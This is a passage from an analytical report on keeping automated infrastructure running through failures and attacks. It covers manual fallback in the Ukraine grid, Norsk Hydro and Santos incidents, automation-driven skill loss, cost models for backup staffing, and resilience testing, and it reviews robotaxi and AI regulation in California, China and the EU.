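| None | 1.00% | 1.00% | 1.0% |
| 1 day | 0.38% | 0.47% | 1.4% |
| 3 days | 0.08% | 0.35% | 3.0% |
| 7 days | 0.07% | 0.70% | 6.8% |

The best trial of an update lasts about five days for the flaw that attackers are least likely to use and about two days for the middle one. For the flaw under heavy attack, waiting a day or more makes things worse. This is a good reason to sort flaws by urgency, as CISA does, instead of fixing them all at the same speed. These figures are based on the assumption that an attack and a bad update are equally harmful. Recovery from an attack usually takes longer, so the real waits should be somewhat shorter.

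Blocking the vulnerable feature from the internet can give the operator time for a trial. If this cuts the attack risk from 1% to 0.1% a day, a two-day trial brings the total risk down to about 0.33%, a third of the risk of updating everything at once. Many robots can work for two days without a remote diagnostic service, but few can work without the channel that gives them their orders, so the operator should find out beforehand which connections it can close.

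Keeping some machines on the old version protects against faults that, like Microsoft's, appear months after the trial has ended. But those machines also keep every flaw that the new version fixes. Suppliers can reduce this problem by issuing urgent security fixes separately from new features, so that these machines can get the fixes without the rest of the update. Those fixes still go to every machine, so they need a short trial of their own.

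The port with 40 driverless tractors could update four of them on the first day and another 26 three days later, and leave ten on the old version for a month with only security fixes. If the new version then failed, the ten would still move 30 containers an hour, a quarter of normal traffic, without calling in any drivers. During that month, the port would need to keep the old version ready to install on the other 30 tractors.

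## Keeping the ability to run a service by hand

Keeping ten tractors on old software protects the port against a bad new version, but not against the loss of its mobile network. If the network failed, the port would have only its ten ordinary tractors, which need drivers, a way to tell the drivers where each container goes, and someone with the authority to send them out.

The requirements for manual operation each cost money every year and earn nothing while the machines work, so a site can lose them one at a time without anyone deciding to give up manual operation.

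| What manual running needs | How an automated site loses it |
|---|---|
| People | Staff leave and the site doesn't replace them |
| Skills | New staff learn only the automatic method |
| Records that work offline | Orders, maps and settings exist only on a server |
| Equipment a person can work | Designers remove buttons, seats and aisles to save money and space |
| Authority to switch over | The decision moves to head office or a supplier, which the site may be unable to reach |

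### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3:30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, intruders took control of the computers at three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies and began opening circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. CyOTE's *Ukraine Energy Sector Cyber Attack 2015 Precursor Analysis Report* (2025), from an American programme on the security of industrial equipment, reports that more than 50 substations were affected.

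The intruders also tried to slow the repairs. According to CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which is based on interviews with staff, the intruders wiped computers, ruined devices that linked substations to the control rooms, and scheduled backup power supplies to switch off. Thousands of fake calls blocked one company's phone line, so customers couldn't report that their power was out.

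Crews drove to the substations, switched them from automatic to manual and closed the breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours, according to SANS, an American cybersecurity training institute. Switching to manual probably mattered as much as closing the breakers, because otherwise an intruder with remote control could have opened them again.

The crews could do this because they knew where to go and because, as E&E News reports, the substations still had Soviet-era manual controls. Frequent power cuts in previous years had probably kept the crews in practice too. But the companies were without automatic control for much longer than their customers were without power. *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert* (Sobczak and Behr, 2016) reports that the hardest-hit companies worked in manual mode for months because they couldn't trust their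 networks.

A larger or more automated utility probably could not do the same. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) reports that one company had 30 substations disconnected for three hours. If a crew needs an hour for each substation, including the drive, ten crews can restore 30 substations in three hours, but they would need 30 hours to restore 300. Marty Edwards, who then ran the American government's response team for industrial control systems, told E&E News that manual control is easier to maintain in one small region than across several states.

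### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

On 19 March 2019, ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, spread through the computers of Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium company with 35,000 employees in 40 countries. The company shut down its whole network and refused to pay. Most factories could carry on for a while because their production machines didn't depend directly on that network, according to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*. But they had lost their customer lists and order books.

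Hydro's updates, and a report in Insurance Journal (2019), show how output recovered in the first nine days.

| Date | Most extrusion plants | Building Systems unit | Smelters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 March | 50%, for the extrusion business as a whole | Included in the 50% | Running, partly by hand |
| 26 March | 70–80% | Almost at a standstill | Normal, with more manual work |
| 28 March | 80–85% | 40–50% | Normal, with more manual work |

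The percentages measure output without the office network, so they overstate what people achieved by hand. Many machines probably ran as usual while staff delivered orders on paper.

Some of Hydro's machines needed people to run them, and nobody on the staff had ever done it. Retired employees came back to help, and the press reported that pensioners had saved the company. Halvor Molland, Hydro's communications chief, wouldn't go that far, but he told the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority that automation had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to restore some manual controls.

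Hydro's plant in Lichtervelde, Belgium, worked almost normally throughout the ransomware attack because its sales manager, who distrusted the computer system, printed out all the orders every Monday. Elsewhere, staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed customer data. Hydro also had emergency plans for the company, each business area and each plant, according to *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019), which was written for Microsoft, a company that helped with the recovery. Such plans can let a plant manager switch to manual work without waiting for head office.

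The attack cost Hydro about 800 million Norwegian kroner, and Hydro (2019) estimated that the first week alone cost 300 to 350 million. Hydro's *Operational and market update first quarter 2019* (2019) shows that extrusion sales fell 8% from a year earlier, to 333,000 tonnes, though the company had planned part of that fall. If sales ran at about two-thirds of normal for the last 13 days of the quarter, the attack would have cut the quarter's sales by about 5%.

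### The Port of Santos, November 2026

A cyberattack disabled the port authority's systems at the Brazilian port of Santos on 6 November 2026. Folha's *Porto de Santos diz que recuperou 70% de cópias de arquivos* (2026) reports that route scheduling, arrival records and billing were then done by hand. Ships kept moving, but companies at the port said that tighter security checks slowed loading and unloading.

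The container terminals could keep handling cargo because their own computer systems exchange data with the port authority's but work independently. The port authority handled documents through a federal government system that the attack had not affected. It also put extra guards on the gates, according to Último Segundo's *Porto de Santos confirma ataque cibernético* (2026). People at Santos found another way to do the paperwork, but no account describes them taking over from automated cranes or vehicles.

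Nobody has published how much of its normal output Santos kept. The port authority reported no stoppages, but MundoMaritimo's *Puerto de Santos restablece sistemas digitales y continúa la recuperación de datos* (2026) reports that on 30 November, 24 days after the attack, the main systems were working again but even October's cargo figures were still missing. Information about ship movements was harder to replace. The port has more than 30 a day and the schedule changes constantly, so the authority said it couldn't provide complete, current data by other means. A weekly printout was enough for a Belgian factory's orders, but at a busy port it would be out of date within hours.

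### How quickly skills disappear

A workforce can lose a skill because individuals forget it or because the people who have it leave. Hydro's trouble with its machines came mostly from people leaving. If a tenth of a plant's staff leave each year and their replacements learn only the automatic method, 35% of the staff can still run the plant by hand after ten years, and 12% after twenty, even if nobody forgets how.

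People in aviation have long worried that pilots who rely on automation will forget how to fly by hand. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* traces the concern to Lisanne Bainbridge's paper *Ironies of Automation*, which described how machines meant to improve a human ability can end up weakening it. In 2009, faulty airspeed readings led the automatic system on Air France flight 447 to hand control to the pilots, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. Accident investigators listed the lack of any training in manual handling at high altitude as a contributing cause. Because the pilots had never practised this skill, the crash is better evidence of the need for training than of forgetting. American regulators now expect airlines to have pilots practise flying by hand, according to *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery*.

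The most discussed measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. Before their clinics introduced AI, experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies. Afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they still did without AI. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) sets out the objections. The study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect the rate. Neither the number of growths found per colonoscopy nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly. An earlier randomised trial had found no benefit from the same class of AI, which makes it less likely that doctors came to depend on it.

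Randomised experiments with AI tools give firmer evidence, but about much shorter periods. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading comprehension questions, half of them with AI help that the researchers then took away. On the last three questions, the AI group solved 76%, compared with 89% for the others. The AI group also skipped more questions.

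*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once help was gone. The second finding is less reliable because weaker players may have asked more often. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reviews such work and concludes that it doesn't establish lasting skill loss. In one study it covers, a maths tutor designed to guide pupils avoided most of the harm that unrestricted AI had done.

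The colonoscopy study is the closest match to infrastructure work because it followed experienced people whose daily work had changed, but it has the weakest design. The randomised experiments are stronger but tested thinking tasks after brief use of AI. None of the studies measured how well people drive a tractor after five years of supervising one that drives itself. An operator can measure this kind of effect by timing its own staff in a drill. Until then, it would be prudent to assume that people who are out of practice will work more slowly.

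### Staffing a warehouse for a week

A hypothetical warehouse ships 20,000 cases a day with robots. Its managers want to be able to ship 30% of that, or 6,000 cases a day, for a week without the robots. A practised person with a cart and a printed list picks 60 cases an hour, or 420 in a seven-hour day. The warehouse therefore needs 15 pickers, plus five people to restock shelves, check orders and load trucks.

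Twenty people a day for seven days makes 140 shifts. If each person works five shifts, the warehouse needs 28 people. If only four in five can come because of illness or holidays, it has to train 35. If lack of practice made the picking take a fifth longer, it would need 42.

| Yearly cost of being ready | Amount |
|---|---|
| Two practice days for 35 people, at $250 a day each | $17,500 |
| Five training days for seven new people, replacing those who leave | $8,750 |
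| Carts, printed lists and ordinary shelving | $20,000 |
| Total | $46,250 |

The warehouse could instead hold extra stock, but the stock has to be somewhere people can reach, such as the customers' own stores. Running at 30% for a week takes 42,000 cases. If a case is worth $30 and holding it costs 20% of its value a year, that stock costs $252,000 a year, over five times as much as the trained staff. Covering a one-day stoppage takes 6,000 cases, which cost $36,000 a year to hold, compared with $38,750 for the 25 trained people needed. Stock is therefore cheaper for short stoppages, and also for a full week if the goods are worth less than about $5.50 a case.

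Another possibility is a mutual-aid contract with a second warehouse that agrees to ship the 6,000 cases a day. Suppose the second warehouse charges $15,000 a year plus $3 for each case it ships, while the first warehouse's own crew would cost an extra $35,000 in wages for the week. If each missing case does $5 of harm, a week without either arrangement costs an extra $210,000.

| A week-long stoppage every | Own staff, cost per year | Contract, cost per year | Neither, cost per year |
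|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | $63,750 | $78,000 | $105,000 |
| 4 years | $55,000 | $46,500 | $52,500 |
| 10 years | $49,750 | $27,600 | $21,000 |

The warehouse should train its own people if it expects a stoppage at least every three years, and sign the contract if it expects one every three to five and a half years. If it expects them less often, it saves money by accepting the loss. That would be wrong for a warehouse that ships medicines, where the contract would pay for itself even with one stoppage a century if each missing case did $50 of harm.

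But a week may be too short a planning period. Santos needed 24 days to get its main systems back, and Molland said most of Hydro had to manage without its computers for six to eight weeks. In a six-week stoppage, the contract's charge of $3 a case comes to $756,000, compared with $210,000 in extra wages. The warehouse's own staff are then cheaper than the contract if such a stoppage happens more than about once in 17 years.

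The contract also won't help if the second warehouse uses the same robots, software or cloud provider and stops on the same day. Even a partner that shares none of these may have promised the same spare capacity to several customers, so the first warehouse should ask how many others have a claim on it.

### When there is no manual mode

Some functions are too fast for people, and some plants leave no room for them. Training more staff doesn't help with either.

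Balancing a grid is too fast. Suppose the island grid with 10,000 MW of demand suddenly runs short by 1,100 MW, as it did when its inverters disconnected together. Until something responds, the frequency falls at a rate of

f₀ × ΔP / (2 × H × S),

where f₀ is the normal 50 Hz, ΔP is the shortage and S is the capacity of the spinning machines in the island's power stations, about 6,000 MW. H is the number of seconds for which the energy stored in their motion could replace their full output, here 4. The frequency falls by about 1.1 Hz a second, so it drops from 50 Hz to 49 Hz in less than a second. No control-room operator could find the cause in that time, let alone telephone a substation.

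The fallback has to be a simpler automatic device. A relay in each substation can measure the frequency locally and cut off a set block of customers when the frequency drops too far. It needs no network connection and no software shared with the main control system. Together, the relays have to cut 500 MW, the 5% of demand that the island's reserve can't cover.

People can take over once the frequency is steady. If the shortage lasts, the operator can divide customers into 20 equal groups and cut off one group at a time for two hours, so each group loses power once every 40 hours. Hospitals can stay connected if the operator draws up the list beforehand.

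Simple devices protect only against the failures their designers had in mind, which is why Spain's relays didn't help when the voltage rose in April 2025. An operator needs an independent response for each kind of fast failure, including high voltage. The devices also need protection from tampering. The Polish wind and solar farms kept generating when they lost their communication links in December 2025, but the intruders had disabled protective relays at two sites.

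Michael Assante of SANS and two colleagues argue for bringing back older analogue controls, which have no software to attack, to protect the most important grid equipment. Cris Thomas, a strategist at the security firm Tenable, called pursuing manual operation at the expense of cyberdefence "a step backward" and preferred better patching and more secure code. He is right that a utility shouldn't neglect its defences to keep old controls, but it needs some of both, because patching makes an intrusion less likely and doesn't restore power after one. E&E News also quotes Scott Aaronson of the Edison Electric Institute, an association of electricity companies, who said that putting all the emphasis on protection would be "professional malpractice".

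Other sites cannot be run by hand because nobody designed them for people to work in. In some automated warehouses, robots run on top of a grid of stacked bins with no aisles, so trained pickers would have nowhere to walk. The owner could keep the fastest-selling goods on ordinary shelves. If a tenth of the products account for 30% of the orders, people can fill those orders from a small part of the building. The rest of the plan is to reduce service, with a list of which customers get goods first and an instruction to turn away incoming trucks before they fill the yard.

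A factory may need a planned shutdown instead. Hydro switched its potlines, which process molten aluminium and have to run 24 hours a day, to manual operation where possible (Carrier Management, 2019). Molland told Briggs that an uncontrolled loss of power to heavy machinery could cause severe accidents. CISA advises operators to plan for safe operation or safe shutdown, and to assume that the control system is actively working against them. A shutdown that relies on that control system would then fail, so at least one stop switch should be wired directly to the equipment.

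## Testing resilience and holding operators to it

Backups such as a wired stop switch, a crew of practised pickers or a row of parking bays may still fail the first time they are needed. Spain had plans for restarting power stations without outside supply, but several of those restarts failed in April 2025. Operators can test for such failures at a quiet time they choose, and some governments now require some of this testing by law.

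### Four ways to test

A tabletop exercise, in which managers talk through an invented emergency hour by hour, is the cheapest kind of test. It takes a morning and doesn't interrupt operations. It is good at finding confusion among people, such as two managers who each think the other has the authority to call in drivers, or a contact list that exists only on the server that has supposedly failed. But it can't find a problem that nobody in the room knows about. If the port's driverless tractors need a satellite signal to reach their parking bays and no one has thought of that, the managers will wrongly assume that the tractors can park without one.

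Switching off a shared input on purpose would expose that mistake, because the real machines have to respond. The test would reduce output and create some danger, so it makes sense to start with a few machines and keep someone ready to restore the input.

In a simulated regional outage, several organisations respond as if they had all lost the same service on the same day, such as power across a county. Each may have a sound plan, but the exercise shows where the plans conflict, for example when three hospitals and a port all expect the same fuel trucks.

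In a stress test, an authority sends every operator in a sector the same questions about one scenario and combines the answers. ENISA has written a handbook for these tests, which Polit-X describes as a light method that few authorities use yet. ENISA recommends announcing the scope and how the results will be used beforehand, according to CADE's *ENISA unveils cyber stress testing handbook to strengthen critical infrastructure resilience*. This is sensible because an operator that expects a fine for a bad answer will be tempted to give an overly positive one. Even honest answers mostly show what operators believe about their own resilience.

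### What published tests have found

In October 2014 the EU published the results of a test of how its members would cope with a long interruption of gas supplies. EUbusiness reports that members and their partner countries, excluding Ukraine, could have ended up 5 to 9 billion cubic metres short even after finding other sources. The damage in the worst-hit countries depended heavily on whether governments kept gas flowing to their neighbours or closed their borders, which no gas company could have learned by checking its own plans.

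The next large round, in 2023, is much harder to judge because no results appear to be public. EU governments had agreed to encourage energy operators to run voluntary stress tests by the end of that year, covering only deliberate, man-made threats. The Council of the EU's *Presidency Report* (2023) found that most of the planned tests were on schedule, but it gives no results. The European Commission presented its final assessment in May 2024, but the Austrian Parliament's *Presentation by the Commission of the final assessment of 2023 Stress Test* (2024) lists the document as "LIMITE", a marking that restricts circulation.

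Governments have good reason to keep weak points secret, because a list of them would help an attacker. But the gas test shows that they can publish totals without naming individual pumping stations. Limiting the assessment to hostile acts also matters, because such a test had no reason to include the kind of overvoltage that cut power in Spain and Portugal eleven months later.

Written plans seem no better. A Council of the EU document reports that the risk scenarios in most national plans were too superficial to show their concrete effects, and the plans gave no figures for how a gas crisis would affect electricity.

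Cyber Europe, the EU's large cybersecurity exercise, focused on energy in 2024 (ENISA, *Cyber Europe tests the EU Cyber Preparedness in the Energy Sector*). Tech Monitor (2024) reported that ENISA would turn the findings into an after-action report. Exercises like this mainly train the people who respond to an attack. Published results are hard to find for drills that cut a working fleet off from positioning or remote help.

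### A test for one fleet

The port with forty driverless tractors could run its own test in six steps:

1. Write down the minimum first. Here it is 30 containers an hour, starting within an hour of the loss and lasting three hours, with normal work back within an hour of the input's return.
2. Remove positioning by disconnecting the tractors' receivers. Broadcasting a jamming signal is illegal in most countries and could affect ships.
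3. Restore positioning, wait for normal work to resume, then remove communications.
4. Restore communications, then have the remote staff stop answering while the network stays up.
5. Each time, record the containers moved, the lanes blocked and the time to recover.
6. Try each loss on four tractors before trying it on all forty, and keep people out of the lanes.

The port normally moves 120 containers an hour. It has two recovery crews, two remote agents, and ten ordinary tractors with drivers on hand. A driverless tractor needs help about once every two hours of driving. If it loses contact or waits more than a minute for help, it heads for a marked bay. In the invented results below, the ordinary tractors stay idle during the remote staff test.

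| Input removed | Tractors stuck in lanes | Containers in the first hour | Hourly rate after three hours | Time to normal after the input returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positioning | 40 | 0 | 0 | 10 minutes |
| Communications | 4 | 20 | 30 | 10 minutes |
| Remote staff | None | 94 | 27 | 47 minutes |

The port fails the positioning test because the tractors can't find their bays and the crews need 3 hours and 20 minutes to clear the lanes. The port can stop the test after an hour, when the crews have moved only 12 machines. It could fix the problem by putting reflectors along the lanes for the tractors' own scanners to follow.

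When remote staff are lost, the tractors park one by one as they need help, and after about 2 hours and 45 minutes the rate drops below 30. The drivers have to be out by then. In a one-hour test, this looks like the mildest problem because most tractors haven't needed help yet. Recovery takes longer because two agents have to answer requests from the 31 parked tractors, at three minutes each.

The port would lose at most about 570 container moves to all three tests, less than five hours' work. If 36 of 40 tractors reach their bays in one trial, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 76% to 97%. At the low end, nine or ten might get stuck, and the crews would need 50 minutes, which is still within the hour. A new software version could change these results, so the port should repeat the test after each major update. It should also test losing positioning and communications together,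 because one jammer can block both.

### What the rules demand now

| Rule or guidance | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| California: a person answers first responders within 30 seconds | In force since 1 July 2026 |
| California: duties for fleetwide failures | Law since 30 September 2026, applies from 1 July 2028 |
| China: new robotaxi licences | Frozen in April, available again in some cities since July |
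| EU AI Act: safety components in infrastructure | Duties start on 2 December 2027 |
| EU directive on critical entities | In force, with duties for each operator ten months after its government notifies it |
| US and allied guidance on isolation and on AI in operational technology | Voluntary |

Under a 2024 California law, a company with driverless cars on the road must staff a phone line for emergency officials and answer within 30 seconds. The person who answers must know where the cars are and be able to stop them or have them moved. Calls over the voice link in each robotaxi must be answered just as quickly. If officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to direct its fleet away. The emergency provisions of the matching regulations take effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen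 Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) adds that companies must report immobilised vehicles, and that the department can limit a fleet's size, area or speed.

During San Francisco's blackout in December 2025, a dispatcher spent up to 53 minutes on one call to Waymo. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called the gap between that and the new limit "massive", KQED reported. A company could close that gap cheaply, though. The dispatchers' 31 calls over about five hours would have kept one person busy about half the time, including time on hold, and with three people on duty, one would nearly always have been free. The extra staff would have helped an ambulance stuck behind one particular car, but they would not have shortened the queue of cars waiting for remote staff.

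The newer law, SB 1246, addresses whole fleets. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), it defines a fleetwide failure as one that comes from shared software, communications, navigation or another shared system and stops a substantial number of a company's vehicles in one area. This is very close to how engineers define a common-cause failure. From July 2028, a company must immediately give emergency dispatchers the location and status of the affected cars, and send technicians to those it can't recover remotely. It must have enough staff to answer every request at once and enough communications capacity for the largest number of simultaneous remote sessions. It must also hand over its records every quarter, and the state will publish a summary for each company.

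Each company works out that largest number from its own hazard analysis, so an optimistic analysis leads to a small requirement. The staffing duty also lapses when a wider telecoms failure cuts the cars' connection, which is likely in the disasters that stop the most cars.

The penalties are modest. A court can impose up to $5,000 for each failure to notify or send help, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that obstructs an emergency for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The three obstructions that San Francisco documented in December would have brought at most $30,000 in penalties under the second provision. Phil Koopman, the driverless car safety researcher, said of the state's new traffic citations that a fine of several hundred dollars doesn't mean much to a big company (ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*). The power to shrink a company's fleet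 is probably a stronger threat than these fines.

### China's freeze and restart

China suspended new robotaxi licences after the Wuhan outage, so companies could not add cars, begin new trials or enter more cities. Three agencies met officials from the cities with robotaxis in April and told them to review their own safety, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* reports. Fleets already running outside Wuhan continued to operate, according to statements from Pony.ai and WeRide in The Standard. Regulators had also frozen licences for several months from late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that robotaxis threatened taxi drivers' jobs.

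The industry review ended in late June, and licensing then resumed in some cities. Momenta's permit for trials in Shenzhen was among the first (The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026)). By late October, Xpeng had permission to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, and a Volkswagen joint venture had a licence to test less automated cars in Hefei (China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026)). Most of what is known about the freeze comes from unnamed officials and insiders, since the ministries did not comment.

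A freeze limits how many machines the next fault can stop, but it doesn't fix the fault. Because neither Baidu nor the government has published the cause, rival companies can't check their own systems for it. Officials are drafting new rules on highly automated driving, which may include more detail.

### Europe's later dates

The EU's AI Act covers AI that serves as a safety component in digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. According to FEDIL, the duties include risk management, automatic logs, human oversight and a formal conformity assessment. Sharma and Pursiainen note that, where relevant, the system also needs built-in limits that it can't override. These limits resemble the separate controller proposed for the island's home batteries.

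Those duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law took effect (Cooley) that moved them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products (Lewis Silkin, 2026). The delay gives a committee time to write the technical standards (Data Protection Report, 2026). Under the amendment, the Act no longer applies directly to machinery, and the Commission can add AI requirements to the separate machinery rules (SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*). Those rules probably cover a port's driverless tractors. The Act would not apply to solar inverters with fixed cut-offs or to simple refrigeration controllers, because neither uses AI.

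The directive on critical entities fits the problem better, because it starts from the service an operator provides and covers accidents as well as attacks. Once a government has named an operator as critical, the operator must take technical, security and organisational measures to stay resilient (EU Reporter's *New guidelines to enhance the resilience of critical infrastructure in the EU*). Governments had until July 2026 to name these operators, so many of the duties won't apply before mid-2027.

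Other European rules are also behind schedule. A 2024 cybersecurity code for cross-border electricity gave governments until December 2024 to appoint an authority. The European Commission page on the code lists an authority for only 18 of the 27 countries, and four of those are still waiting for national legislation. CERRE's *Cyber Resilience as a Pillar of European Energy Security* (2025) recommends fully implementing existing laws before adding more. It also finds that energy planning does not account enough for dependence on satellites.

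### Guidance on running alone

In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, an initiative that asks operators to assume that phone networks, the internet and suppliers may be unreliable and that intruders may already have some access to their control systems. According to TechInformed, it also asks them to choose their most critical customers, set a service target for them and prepare to run in isolation for weeks to months. The port's driverless vehicles in the table of shared inputs can run for an hour without the cloud but stop immediately without the mobile network.

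On 28 July, CISA, Australia's cybersecurity centre and other partners published a guide to cutting vital equipment off from other networks (CISA (2026); Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026)). WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* suggests that water utilities map every connection, test a plan for isolating in stages and keep a printed copy. The nine-agency principles on AI in operational technology are also advice. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, expects CI Fortify to matter anyway, because insurers and courts may measure an operator against it after an incident.

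### Should there be more rules?

California's cities wanted robotaxi companies to do more than answer the phone quickly. Conklin (2026) argued on the cities' behalf that companies had no duty to send anyone to a stalled car, which left the job to emergency crews (*Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities*). Dave Cortese, the state senator behind SB 1246, said that deployment was outpacing oversight (Senator Cortese's office, *No Driver, No Oversight?*).

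The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* (2026) opposed an early draft of the bill that required one remote worker for every three vehicles and a technician on the scene within ten minutes. It called such numbers arbitrary and argued that the state should first see how its new regulations worked. The industry's association had praised those regulations as a "clear, workable path" (CBS News' *Driverless cars in California can now get traffic tickets*).

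The objection to the ratio was sound, because a fixed ratio requires the same number of staff per car even if a company builds cars that need less help. For 1,000 cars, it would have required 334 people even on a quiet night. In the earlier blackout example, with two-minute answers, about 250 people could respond without delay if each car asked for help after every 6 minutes of driving, and about 63 could do so if each car asked after every 30. Legislators dropped both numbers, and the final law mostly specifies required results, which is closer to what critics had asked for.

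Waymo told KQED that its cars have 88% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is true, rules that slow its expansion leave more people exposed to more dangerous drivers. But a crash rate doesn't count the ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after encountering a stopped car, so a fleet can be safer per mile and still do badly in an emergency.

Supporters of lighter rules also argue that operators already have ample reason to avoid stoppages. Waymo did change its software after the blackout, before the 30-second rule applied, and Baidu lost months of business in Wuhan. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, an essay published in July by the American research organisation RAND, Jackson (2026) extends the incentive argument to whole countries. Jackson describes competition in AI as a sprint to build advanced systems followed by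 a marathon of using them. Success in the marathon depends on the benefit left over after accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson finds that American, Chinese and European AI strategies all discuss risk but don't treat the ability to manage it as a source of national advantage.

Jackson describes a country that adopts advanced AI later than the leader but has 5% lower accident costs, and eventually overtakes it. The time this takes depends on the size of those costs. If AI brings each country 100 a year, accidents cost the leader 95 and the runner-up starts five years late, the runner-up catches up about ten years after the leader began. If accidents cost the leader only 20, catching up takes more than 400 years. So the argument for a national advantage is strong only if accidents cancel out most of the benefit. Jackson acknowledges that resilience matters less in the milder scenarios,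 and that the costs seen so far have been fairly modest.

The advice to infrastructure operators still applies without that race. Jackson tells them to limit what AI systems may do, to be able to find out quickly what went wrong, and to keep a way of running without AI despite the cost. Jackson also points out that operators may do too little, because a less careful partner can still bring down a firm that protects itself, and because some of the harm from a firm's own failures falls on others.

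The larger of the two invented ports shows how wide that gap can be. A five-day stoppage of all its driverless vehicles caused $61.5 million of harm, mostly to customers with empty shelves. An independent second supplier reduced the average harm by $1.2 million a year. If the port pays only $100 for each late container, the second supplier saves it about $16,000 a year and costs $800,000. The port won't pay for one unless a contract or a law makes it bear more than two-thirds of its customers' losses.
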